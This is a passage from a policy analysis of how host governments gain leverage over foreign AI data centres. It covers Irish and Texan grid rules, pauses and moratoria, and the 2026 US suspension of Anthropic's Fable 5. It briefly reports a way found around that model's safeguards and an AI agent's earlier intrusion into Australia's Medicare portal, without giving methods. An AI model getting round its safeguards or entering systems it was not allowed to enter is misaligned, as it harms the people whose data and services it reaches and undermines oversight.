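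The government may even have held back because it wanted investment, as Thomas and Worrall's model would suggest. The Straits Times describes it as keen to attract American AI companies, and a ministry that wanted the Sydney campus built could reasonably have kept the two matters separate. Public opinion gave the government a reason to be less restrained, since in an August survey 44 per cent of Australians saw AI as a risk and only 17 per cent as an opportunity.

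The breach is a weak test of the obsolescing bargain because it happened before OpenAI had sunk significant money into Australia. A similar incident after the campus opens would be a better test. Even then, ministers would have to decide what to ask for, since the agent did not need a data centre in Sydney to enter the Medicare portal.

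## Ireland and Texas: new terms through the electricity grid

Ireland and Texas already have many data centres in operation, so they show better than Britain or Australia what governments do once the capital is sunk. Both have used their control of the electricity grid to change the terms. Most of their new rules apply only to sites not yet connected to the grid, but in 2026 Ireland also imposed a demanding rule on sites already in operation.

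### Ireland's terms for new sites

Ireland's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, says data centres' share of national electricity demand rose from 5 per cent in 2015 to 22 per cent in 2024, and that existing contracts should take it to 31 per cent by 2034. The Irish Times' *New data centres designed for AI* (2026) reports a newer projection of about 35 per cent by 2035.

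Nearly all the sites are in or around Dublin. In November 2021 the CRU told the grid companies to offer a data centre a connection only if this was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. The CRU did not regard this as a moratorium, but the law firm William Fry's briefing *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections* describes the effect as a de facto moratorium.

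A new connection policy replaced that direction in December 2025. Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025) sets out its main terms:

- A site that can draw 10 megawatts or more must provide the same amount of generation or storage, on site or nearby, which must take part in the wholesale electricity market. The site cannot reach full power until this is ready.
- A site between 1 and 10 megawatts must be able to generate all its own power.
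- Both must meet at least 80 per cent of their yearly demand from additional Irish renewable projects, within six years of first receiving power.
- The grid companies must consider whether the local network can cope.

If the owner later breaks the generation or renewables rule, the grid company can reduce the power the site may draw. Matheson expects any such cut to be temporary (*Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision*, 2026), though the policy does not explicitly limit its duration. The host has therefore included a lasting penalty in the entry terms, which the company accepts while it can still build elsewhere.

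The policy has not reopened Dublin to new data centres. *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026), by EirGrid, the state-owned company that runs the high-voltage grid, calls the area "fully constrained". The generators that new sites must have would add to the current that flows during a short circuit, which already threatens to exceed what Dublin's circuit breakers can handle. EirGrid thinks Galway, Limerick and Cork could take 150 to 300 megawatts between them, mostly from the mid-2030s, while companies have expressed interest in 6,000 megawatts.

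The table shows which Irish rules reach sites that already have a connection.

| Rule | What it requires | Does it reach connected sites? |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 direction | The grid must be able to support a new connection | No |
| 2025 generation and storage rule | Capacity to match the site's maximum demand | Only if they apply for more power |
| 2025 renewables rule | 80 per cent additional Irish renewable electricity | Only if they apply for more power |
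| Emergency curtailment | Lower demand when the grid operator orders it | Yes, if they connect at 110 kilovolts or above |
| 2026 grid-fault rule | Staying connected through brief faults | Yes, if they connect to the high-voltage transmission grid |
| Interruptible gas supply (proposed) | Accepting gas cuts when national demand is extreme | No; only new large connections |

Older data centres face stricter emergency curtailment than new ones, because a new data centre that meets the generation rule is exempt. Grid operators seldom order curtailment. A record of the Oireachtas (2024), Ireland's parliament, reports no such orders in the previous year.

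### The 2026 rule for running sites

When the grid's voltage dips briefly, many data centres switch at once to their own backup power to protect their equipment. If several large sites do this together, the grid suddenly has more electricity than it needs, which can destabilise it. elDiarioAR's *Irlanda toma medidas ante el “significativo riesgo” de apagones* reports that a fault at a Dublin substation on 6 June 2026 cut data-centre demand by about 480 megawatts, or 52 per cent. EirGrid calculated that some faults could cut it by 90 per cent. Data centres were drawing about 1,000 megawatts that month, so such a fault would remove about 900 megawatts, the most that EirGrid thinks the system can withstand.

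On 22 September the CRU approved a rule that large users on the transmission grid, including existing ones, must stay connected during such faults. The rule took effect five weeks later. Few sites could comply by then, so a data centre can ask for up to 24 more months to comply. In return it must accept a cap on the average power it draws each month.

The cap can take away capacity that the owner has already contracted for. Arthur Cox's *Energy update* (2026) explains that EirGrid proposed to base the cap on the site's highest monthly consumption in 2025. Suppose a site has a contract for 100 megawatts but averaged 60 in its busiest month. Until it complies, it would have to keep its monthly average to 60 and its short peaks to 66. If the owner had planned to use the other 40 megawatts for AI chips and had nowhere else to run them, it could lose up to $80 million a month in revenue at the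 Carnegie model's prices.

Arthur Cox calls it unusual for such a framework to affect customers' rights under their connection agreements in this way. Operators won some changes before the final decision. Mondaq's *Energy Update* reports that data centres now have six months, instead of three, to submit a compliance plan. But the CRU kept the 24-month limit and rejected a proposal to let a company share its caps among several sites.

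This is a clear case of a host quickly changing the terms after the capital was sunk. It is weaker evidence of opportunism, because the rule has an engineering purpose and also covers large factories. It is too early to know how owners will respond. Their compliance plans are due in April 2027, and the grace period ends in autumn 2028.

### Ireland's dependence on the companies' taxes

Some of the companies that own these sites also have leverage over Ireland. In recent years corporation tax has supplied more than a quarter of the state's tax revenue, and ten companies have paid more than half of that corporation tax. The tax authority does not name the ten, but Apple and Microsoft are widely believed to be among them.

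Most of this tax has little to do with data centres. Companies pay it on worldwide profits that they record in Ireland, often because an Irish subsidiary owns valuable patents or software. A company could transfer those rights to another country without moving its data centres. The 15 per cent minimum tax rate that many countries now apply to large groups has reduced the savings from moving, but the tax base is still much easier to move than a building.

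Suppose a new charge on one company's data centres would raise €50 million a year, and the company pays €2 billion a year in corporation tax. If the charge increased the chance of the company moving its profits abroad by more than 2.5 percentage points, the government could expect to lose money. The government would then have a strong reason not to impose the charge, even if the company could never afford to abandon the buildings.

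Ireland has tried hard to protect its reputation with such investors. In 2016 the European Commission ordered it to collect about €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple. The Irish government fought the order alongside Apple until 2024, when the European Union's highest court ruled against them.

The CRU still restricted new connections in Dublin despite Ireland's dependence on corporation tax. Excluding Apple's back tax, corporation tax receipts rose from about €15 billion in 2021 to about €28 billion in 2024, so the restrictions evidently did not drive the largest payers away. Companies that already had sites may not have minded much, since the shortage of new connections made their existing ones more valuable.

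### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas is a domestic case. Most of the large owners are American, so investment treaties rarely matter, and a company can move to another state without an export licence for its chips. The comparison is still useful because the sunk capital is of the same kind.

Texas's Senate Bill 6, which became law on 20 June 2025, deals mainly with very large electricity users, usually those that need at least 75 megawatts. Butler Snow's *Texas legislature adopts new law regarding large load interconnection and operation* explains that developers seeking a connection must pay $100,000 towards a study of its effects. They must also disclose whether they are considering a similar project elsewhere in Texas that might replace this one. This should help the grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), identify developers who have applied in several places but intend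 to build in only one.

The law spares older sites from its two main burdens:

- Large users must contribute to the cost of connecting them, but COMPASS (2025), a University of Texas guide, notes that this applies only to agreements signed after the law took effect.
- When supply runs so short that utilities have to cut customers off, they can now cut off data centres as well. This covers non-critical users that take power at transmission voltage and connected after 31 December 2025. The utility must have the necessary equipment and procedures in place before it connects them.

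ERCOT must also set up a service that pays users of at least 75 megawatts to reduce demand in an emergency. Foley & Lardner's *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads* reports that these users must get at least 24 hours' notice. The service is voluntary, so it gives the state no power to impose terms.

Older sites may still face higher bills. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, regulators must review how they divide the cost of the transmission network among types of customer and amend the rules by the end of 2026. A new division would presumably change what operating data centres pay, whenever they were connected.

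Texas and Ireland have treated older data centres in opposite ways in an emergency. Texas's new curtailment rule applies to a data centre that connects in 2027 but not to one that connected in 2024, whereas Ireland requires the older site to comply with curtailment orders.

### The pause in Texas and New York's moratorium

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT and the state's utility commission to stop connecting new data centres until they had audited the projects. Large users had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and data centres accounted for about 90 per cent of the requests, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). Developers had to disclose their ownership, financing, public subsidies, use of power and water, and effects on neighbours.

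The order did not reduce the power supply of any running site. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) estimated that the order could delay about 300 large data centres but that it left out many other projects. Those with their own generators and no connection to ERCOT's grid appeared to be exempt. FOX 26 Houston's *Gov. Abbott orders pause for all data centers* reports that Abbott closed much of that gap in September by telling the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centres. Gas generators need air permits, so developers could no longer avoid the pause by producing their own electricity.

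The audit ended in November and the environmental regulator began reviewing permits again. By 5 November, 93 per cent of companies had answered the request for information. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that the state had not published the findings, and that SpaceX had already received an air permit for a $24 billion data centre. The only certain gain for Texas was the information, which it collected in about three months. In the Carnegie model, a delay of that length to the opening of a 100-megawatt project would cost $178 million, so answering was much cheaper than refusing.

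Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January 2027 and has promised an immediate moratorium until legislators agree on stricter rules. The moratorium could apply to some of the projects that have just passed Abbott's audit.

New York's measure also focuses on new capacity. In July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul suspended state environmental permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year, while officials write common standards. Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose data center moratorium* (2026) reports that applications already judged complete can go ahead. *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction* (Kosek and Lee, 2026) notes that the order covers expansion as well as construction, so it affects running sites only if their operators expand them. Digital Realty, a data-centre company, told Reuters that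 the pause would probably push investment to other states.

### Queues, expansions and tax exemptions

Like Britain, Ireland and Texas found it easiest to impose terms on companies waiting for permission. Such a company has usually bought land, ordered equipment and promised capacity to customers, so the threat of delay gives the host government some leverage before most of the capital is sunk.

Texas may strengthen this leverage by making it expensive to leave the queue. The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) describes draft rules under which a developer that withdraws must pay the utility's costs and gets back only 20 per cent of what remains of its deposit. If it had deposited $10 million and the utility had spent $2 million, it would recover $1.6 million of the remaining $8 million. The other $6.4 million would be a sunk cost before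 construction began, though regulators were considering larger refunds.

A government that relies too much on delay can lose the project. Apple announced an €850 million data centre at Athenry, in the west of Ireland, in 2015 and dropped it in 2018 after planning appeals and court cases. It had sunk little money there and could use its other sites.

A company that wants to expand an existing data centre has to rejoin the queue for a grid connection. Suppose its next 50 megawatts are worth 30 more at that site than anywhere else, and a new security rule would cost it 5 for the extension and 10 for the older halls. If officials allow the expansion only if the whole site follows the rule, the company pays 15 and still gains 15 by expanding there rather than elsewhere. Because the company has agreed to the new terms for the older halls, it would find it hard to claim compensation later.

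Ireland does not appear to use expansions in this way, since its 2025 policy attaches the new terms to the additional capacity. Opportunities to do so are also limited, because many data centres can grow for years without applying for more capacity. Irish data centres have contracts for about 2,000 megawatts but were drawing only about half of that in June 2026. Operators can also replace chips without a new connection, unless the new equipment needs more power than the contract allows.

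Owners may need tax exemptions more regularly, each time they replace their hardware. Texas exempts qualifying data centres from its 6.25 per cent sales tax on equipment, and Abbott wanted the next legislature to end financial incentives for the industry. Hochul has promised to seek the repeal of New York's sales tax exemption for large sites. At Epoch AI's prices, replacing the hardware at a 100-megawatt site costs about $3 billion, so losing the Texas exemption would add almost $190 million each time. A repeal could therefore affect sites already operating even if it applied only to future purchases. But the owner would know about the tax before buying the chips, and could install them in another state.

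### Why governments spared most running sites

The Irish grid-fault rule is strong evidence that governments also have leverage over companies that have already built. The CRU changed the terms for sites that were already operating, at five weeks' notice, and limited their use of power they had already contracted for. It could probably have imposed some of its other rules on older sites too. Spain similarly cut payments to existing solar plants, and most kept producing.

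Applying the renewables rule to older sites would cost their owners little. A site drawing 100 megawatts all year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours, and the rule would cover 80 per cent of that, or about 700,000. If new Irish wind power cost €10 more per megawatt-hour than the owner pays now, the owner would pay an extra €7 million a year. That is too little to make a company abandon a large data centre, so Ireland must have spared the older sites for some other reason.

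The law may partly explain this. European Union rules require grid operators and regulators to act proportionately and without discrimination, and owners can defend their connection agreements in court. A rule to prevent blackouts is easier to justify on those grounds than one that makes an existing customer pay for a new wind farm. EirGrid also cannot connect more generators to Dublin's 110- and 220-kilovolt lines until it has reinforced the network, so most older sites could not comply with the generation rule even if their owners wanted to.

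The governments also seem to have aimed their rules at the electricity demand that worried them most. In Texas, the requests in the queue far exceeded all the demand the grid already supplied, so rules for new sites dealt with most of the problem. In Ireland, the existing sites were the ones that could destabilise the grid, and a rule for new sites alone would not have covered them.

Political choice therefore explains more of the pattern than a lack of leverage, at least for rules that cost owners little. The evidence on expensive rules is thin, because neither government has asked the owners of running sites to bear costs close to what they would lose by leaving. Ireland's tax revenue gives it a reason not to try. Neither government has used its control of the grid to ask for terms on AI models. The closest either came to a security term was the Texas audit's question about who owns each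 project.

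## From control of a site to security and safety terms for AI

Ireland and Texas used their electricity grids to obtain terms about electricity. A government that wanted terms about AI could also threaten to limit or stop a data centre, but the threat works only if it puts pressure on a company that can do what the government wants. The owner of a data centre building, for example, can let an inspector in but cannot test its tenant's next model.

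### Which company can comply

The companies that own and run a site can meet demands about the site itself. Demands about the AI models usually require action by the developer, which may rent a few server halls in the country or have no presence there at all.

| Demand | Who can comply | What the host can check for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Physical protection | Site owner and operator | Nearly everything, by visiting |
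| Reports of break-ins and attempted thefts | Site owner and operator | Whether a known incident went unreported |
| Inspection | Site owner and operator | Chips, power use and entry records, but not what a model does |
| Identity checks on customers | Operator, or the cloud company that signs the contract | The records, but not customers hidden behind a reseller |
| Testing a model before release | Developer | Only what the developer lets it test |
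| Limits on how people may use a model | Developer, and companies that offer the model locally | Use within the country |
| Withdrawal of a model | Developer | Whether local users can still reach it, but not copies abroad |

Suppose an investment fund owns a 100-megawatt site, an American cloud company runs the servers, and a frontier developer in California rents many of them. The host government wants to know who is using large amounts of computing, so it threatens to suspend the site's permit unless someone verifies the identity of every customer renting more than 1,000 chips. The fund, which holds the permit, passes the demand to the cloud company, whose lease requires it to obey local law. The cloud company already knows whom it bills and could verify those customers' identities for perhaps $2 million a year. At the Carnegie model's prices, a new site of this size takes in nearly $200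 million a month, so the cloud company will comply.

Resale makes the rule harder to apply. If the cloud company rents 10,000 chips to a second company, which rents them to twenty others, the cloud company's records list only one customer. The rule would have to make each reseller pass on its customers' names. A reseller abroad might ignore the government, but the cloud company could then refuse to serve that reseller.

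Now suppose the government wants a month to test each of the developer's new models before release, and makes the same threat. The fund and the cloud company could lose a great deal, but they can only pass the demand on to the developer in California. The developer then compares the loss of one site with the cost of a month's delay, which would affect its sales worldwide.

Suppose the developer earns 100 a year and gets 2 per cent of its computing from the site. Losing the site for a year would cost it about 2 if its income fell in proportion, and probably less, since it would drop its least valuable work first. If delays from government testing cost it 3 a year, it will refuse the tests and move its models elsewhere. The threat of closing the site would work only if the developer got more than 3 per cent of its computing from that country. If the government's testers worked alongside the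 developer's own and cost it only 0.5 a year, 2 per cent would be enough. But developers already let Britain's AI Security Institute test their models without any such threat.

The other companies might pay the developer to give in. If a closure would cost the fund and the cloud company 4 between them, they could offer the developer a rent cut worth 2, and everyone would be better off than with the site closed. The developer might still refuse, because if it gave in, other governments would ask for a month too. A large oil company with fields in ten countries had the same reason not to give in to Libya.

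A government could also apply the developer's duty to the site by forbidding the operator to run any model that has not passed a test. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier proposal that operators keep records, verify developers' commitments about their use of computing and enforce regulations. The operator would write the rule into its rental contracts and cut off any tenant that broke it. The operator might struggle to detect a breach, though, because a tenant that rents whole servers usually keeps its work private. The untested model could also run in another country, and the host's residents could still use it over the internet.

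To prevent that, the government needs rules for its market as well as for its data centres, and few governments have them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines places with no frontier developer of their own, including the European Union (EU). Only 22 per cent of the provisions it maps are in binding law. Most duties fall on companies that use or supply AI systems, and almost none of the bodies that evaluate models can act on what they find. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

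The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models offered in the EU, wherever the servers are, and the European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The EU had less than 5 per cent of the world's high-performance AI computing in 2025, so its power over developers must come mainly from controlling access to customers in the EU. How much power it has is uncertain, and Schwab and colleagues cite the argument that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile.

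### What a share of the world's computing is worth

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that hosting gives a government influence even though foreign companies own most of the equipment. They say a company that has sunk capital in the country is easier to "regulate, inspect, and negotiate with" than one that serves it from abroad. The host can tax the company, make it keep certain data in the country and require it to work with local partners. They accept that the host does not automatically control the models trained there, and that a model soon falls behind without its developer's updates. But they expect hosts to have a substantial say in which safety evaluations a model must pass.

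Ireland's grid-fault rule supports the first part of this argument, but there is much less evidence for the claim about safety evaluations. No government appears to have obtained an evaluation by threatening a data centre, and the example of the California developer suggests why doing so would be difficult.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues also compare hosts of computing with the members of OPEC. They think that even a single-digit percentage share of the world's supply could probably inflict real costs, if it "can credibly be taken offline". As a rough calculation, if buyers use 5 per cent less computing when its price rises by 10 per cent, then closing 5 per cent of the world's supply would raise prices everywhere by about 10 per cent.

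AI developers that rent their computing would notice such a price rise. But the companies that own the other 95 per cent would earn more. One of them is Google, which holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. An oil exporter that cuts production gets a higher price for the oil it still sells, but a government that closes a foreign company's data centre gains little from the higher price. Most of the cost would also fall on AI users in general, who have no control over the conduct the host government wants to change.

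In his 2025 essay *Datacenter Delusions*, Leicht doubts that many governments will ever have such a share. He uses a similar yardstick, noting that a major oil power in the 2010s controlled about 5 per cent of world production. A country that hosts data centres might need a larger share, because it has no equivalent of OPEC through which to coordinate with other hosts. Or it might need a smaller one, because nobody can stockpile the output of AI models, so users would feel a cut at once.

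The two sides therefore roughly agree on the share a host would need. They disagree about how many countries can reach it and how much it would help them. Leicht points out that even a country able to run all the AI its economy uses would still have to import its chips and models, so he thinks it would gain only a little independence. He also warns that governments that build data centres without deciding on their purpose may end up with capacity that is too small to matter and too expensive to compete.

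Leicht thought the United Arab Emirates (UAE) might be an exception. He expected it to have the equivalent of about 2 million Nvidia H100 chips through 2026, perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of the world's supply, and called this the best case. He expected the EU's planned "gigafactories" (large AI sites with public support) and France's own projects to supply about 2 per cent between them in early 2027.

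Both forecasts now look too high. The first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus should hold about 100,000 chips. If each did the work of two and a half H100s, they would equal 250,000 H100s, which is an eighth of Leicht's figure and around 1 per cent of the world supply he expected, although the UAE also has smaller sites. Phillips-Robins and colleagues reported in June 2026 that nobody had begun to build any of the gigafactories.

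The latest published shares by country appear to be from 2025, when the United States had about 75 per cent of advanced AI computing, China 14 per cent and everybody else about 11 per cent. Europe's publicly reported large AI data centres together seem to hold less computing than a single site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic. Australia and South Korea had no publicly known large AI cluster in operation. So hardly any host could now make the OPEC-style threat alone.

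A small host may still matter a great deal to one developer. If a country has 1 per cent of the world's AI computing but a single developer rents all of it, that capacity might be a tenth of the developer's total. In the example above, a tenth would easily have been enough to win the month of testing. Libya had a modest share of the world's oil in 1970, but it had nearly all of Occidental's production outside the United States. A host that wants safety terms should therefore focus more on how much its main tenant depends on it than on its rank among countries.

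### When Washington also gives orders

A company that runs a data centre abroad often has to obey two governments. Under international law, a state can claim jurisdiction over what happens on its territory and over its nationals, including companies, elsewhere. American law already requires cloud companies to hand over data they hold in other countries when an American court orders it.

Richardson and colleagues tried to estimate how many foreign data centres the United States could reach in this way. They used an AI search tool to look for projects in each of 193 countries, and checked the results against news articles, government announcements and industry reports. By the third quarter of 2024 they had listed 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, which accounted for 48 per cent of the investment.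 Among projects that reportedly involved AI, the American share of investment was 56 per cent. Projects run by companies from the host country, including Chinese companies in China, accounted for only about 15 per cent of all the investment.

Another estimate puts 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity inside the United States. If American companies also run 48 per cent of the capacity elsewhere, Washington could claim some authority over 76 per cent of the total.

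These numbers are rough because the study uses investment as a stand-in for computing power, and Chinese projects are hard to count. The study identified no operator for 36 per cent of the investment, and American operators accounted for about 75 per cent of the rest. The list also includes planned sites, many of which may never open, as the British experience shows.

American jurisdiction makes little difference to a host that wants guards, fences or identity checks, because Washington has no reason to object and may want the same things. Jurisdiction matters when the two governments give opposite orders, for example if the host tells an American operator to keep a ministry's AI service running and Washington tells it to stop. The company might lose one site if it defies the host, but defying Washington could bring large fines, prosecutions and the loss of American chips for all its sites.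 It will probably obey Washington, however much it has invested in the host country.

A host can avoid this by choosing a domestic operator, though the site may be less capable. The host would still depend on the United States for equipment. In every AI project where Richardson and colleagues could identify the chips, an American company had designed them.

### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could cut off access to an AI model. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 to the public and offered Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed, to fewer customers. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports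 that a US official confirmed the department had sent the order.

The Commerce Department chose to exclude only foreigners, but Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone, while keeping its older models available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes this as necessary to ensure compliance. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that the company did this instead of trying to separate customers by nationality. It also calls the order the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

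Anthropic believed that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration and argued that it revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find, though it had an obvious interest in saying so. *US Govt Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Mythos 5, Fable 5*, citing a Financial Times report, says that Amazon and other companies had raised the concern.

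The government eased some limits on Mythos on 26 June and lifted the rest on 30 June. Anthropic began to restore access the next day, 19 days after the order. Ghaffary and Eastland report, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, that the government got commitments in return. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to address security risks proactively and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. At the government's request, OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to partners that officials had approved.

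Within three weeks, Washington thus influenced how two developers released their models. It has authority over the companies themselves, so it did not need to threaten a data centre.

European politicians mostly concluded that Europe depended too much on the United States. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* quotes a European Commission spokesman, who said emergency measures must not discriminate against partners and Europe needed more technological sovereignty. France's Europe minister, Benjamin Haddad, called for more investment so that Europe would not have to rely on technology that others control, according to Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*. The same article quotes Al Carns, a British MP who had resigned as armed forces minister that week. He said British hospitals had been trying out the model when a foreign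 government switched it off.

24 Chasa's *"Политико": Ограниченията на САЩ за Anthropic оголиха зависимостта на ЕС от AI* reports that France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, described the country as a natural home for data centres because of its abundant low-carbon electricity. But a data centre in France would not have kept Fable 5 available to French users, because the order applied to people based on their nationality, wherever the servers were. French data centres would have helped only if France had another good model to run in them.

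The suspension shows what retaliation against a host could look like, although it was not retaliation itself, since no government had threatened an American data centre. A host that closed one site might lose access to a model used across its economy, including by companies with no connection to the site. It might be unable to enforce even a safety term that the developer had accepted. The June order covered all foreign nationals, so it would presumably have stopped another government's experts from testing Fable 5.

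The damage would depend on how much better the missing model was than the next best one. In June, customers could switch to an older Anthropic model or to a competitor, and the interruption was short. An order covering every American model for a year would be far worse for the host. American developers would also lose their customers there, possibly to Chinese companies, so Washington would probably reserve such an order for a serious dispute.

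### Exchanging a secure site for access

Researchers quoted in The Decoder disagreed about how Europe should respond. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to build and run its own models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete and should instead secure access through contracts tied to data-centre investments and backed by credible trade threats.

Under such a bargain, a government could help a frontier developer build a well-protected data centre in the country. In return, the developer would guarantee local customers the same commercial terms as American customers and give the country's armed forces access comparable to the American military's. The developer would get electricity, computing and a foreign government with an interest in its survival, which might help it in disputes at home. Ghaffary and Eastland mention that Anthropic was suing the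 Pentagon, which had moved to label it a supply-chain risk after contract talks failed.

This proposal has an advantage over Vernon's model because the host asks for its terms at the start, when it can still offer something the developer needs. Its main weakness is that the developer cannot promise what Washington will allow. Anthropic could not have honoured such a guarantee in June without breaking American law. The contract could provide compensation instead, for example by letting the host use a quarter of the site's chips for other models during a suspension. American export rules might limit that too.

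The host may finish its part of the deal once the site is running, but the developer has to provide access for years. A government that has paid for the building and the grid connection could then have little left to withhold if the developer offers it worse terms on the next AI model. The government would be safer supplying some of the electricity under an agreement that lapses if access stops. As in Thomas and Worrall's model, both sides would then have a continuing reason to keep their word.

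### Would a host carry out the threat?

A company has no reason to give in to a threat of closure if it expects ministers to back down, and that expectation will depend largely on who uses the site. Suppose a data centre takes in 200 a month, including 50 that local hospitals, firms and ministries pay for services worth 100 to them. Closing it for a month would cost those users a net 50. If the state also lost 20 in taxes and electricity charges, the closure would cost the country 70, before counting any harm to patients. A new rule worth 2 a month to the host would take almost three years to make up for that, so the company would be right to doubt a threat to close the site over it.

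The company gains bargaining power as local use grows. Vernon expected the host to get stronger as it learned the business, but a country can also become dependent on what the investor provides. Mexican suppliers and dealers, for example, came to depend on foreign carmakers.

The host can make its threat more believable by sparing local users. If the government stopped only the work for foreign customers, the company would lose up to 150 a month and the hospitals would keep their service. Monthly power caps like Ireland's can limit a site without closing it, but they don't determine whose work stops. The company could cut off the hospitals first and blame the government, so officials would have to list the services that must continue and check that the operator could keep them running. The emergency exercises in Britain's Data Centre Covenant might help with this. Identity checks would also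 help the government know which customers to spare.

The threat of a fine is more credible than the threat of any closure, because a fine leaves the servers running for users such as hospitals. The site also serves as security if the company refuses to pay. But the fine has to fall on a company that can get the model tested. Fining the investment fund that owns the building would do no more to achieve that than closing the building.

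### Several hosts acting together

Acting together could help host governments win their hardest demands. In the earlier example, the developer got 2 per cent of its computing from the host and would have lost 3 per cent to a month of testing. Two such hosts would control 4 per cent, which is enough to get the developer to accept one test if they agree to share it. If each insisted on its own month, the loss would double to 6 per cent and the developer would refuse both.

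A group of countries acting together would also leave the developer with fewer places to move its work, but each member would be tempted to accept work the others had driven out. When computing is scarce, there is less spare capacity for that work to move to, but a country that has some would be more tempted because it could ask a high price for it.

The possible members are also fairly weak. Countries other than the United States and China had only about 11 per cent of advanced AI computing in 2025, and American companies probably run much of that. Washington could offer each member better access to chips or models in exchange for leaving the group. But American developers would suffer much more from losing all their European customers than those in one country, so the group would be harder to punish than a single host.

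The Fable suspension made Europe's plans for technological independence more urgent, and several nations were working together on such efforts, according to Semafor's *US’ Mythos restrictions heighten EU tech fears*. Those efforts fall well short of an agreement to close data centres. Some countries could make a stronger threat. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips. A joint threat to withhold either would worry Washington far more than the loss of a few data centres. It would also be much more dangerous to make, and it would not depend on foreign capital already invested in those countries.

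Phillips-Robins and colleagues prefer a coalition of democracies that includes the United States. Its members would jointly research the safety and security of frontier AI and adopt common standards for transparency and incident reporting. The coalition would cover more than three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing, so a developer could hardly avoid its rules by moving. But the United States would have to want the rules, and the other members' data centres would give them little leverage over it if it didn't.

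Incident reporting is probably the easiest place to start. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied already have provisions in at least three of four areas (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and serious-incident reporting). Many of these provisions are not binding, but a group of governments could agree on one form and one deadline without threatening anybody. A developer that had written a report for one of them could then send it to the other nineteen with almost no extra work.
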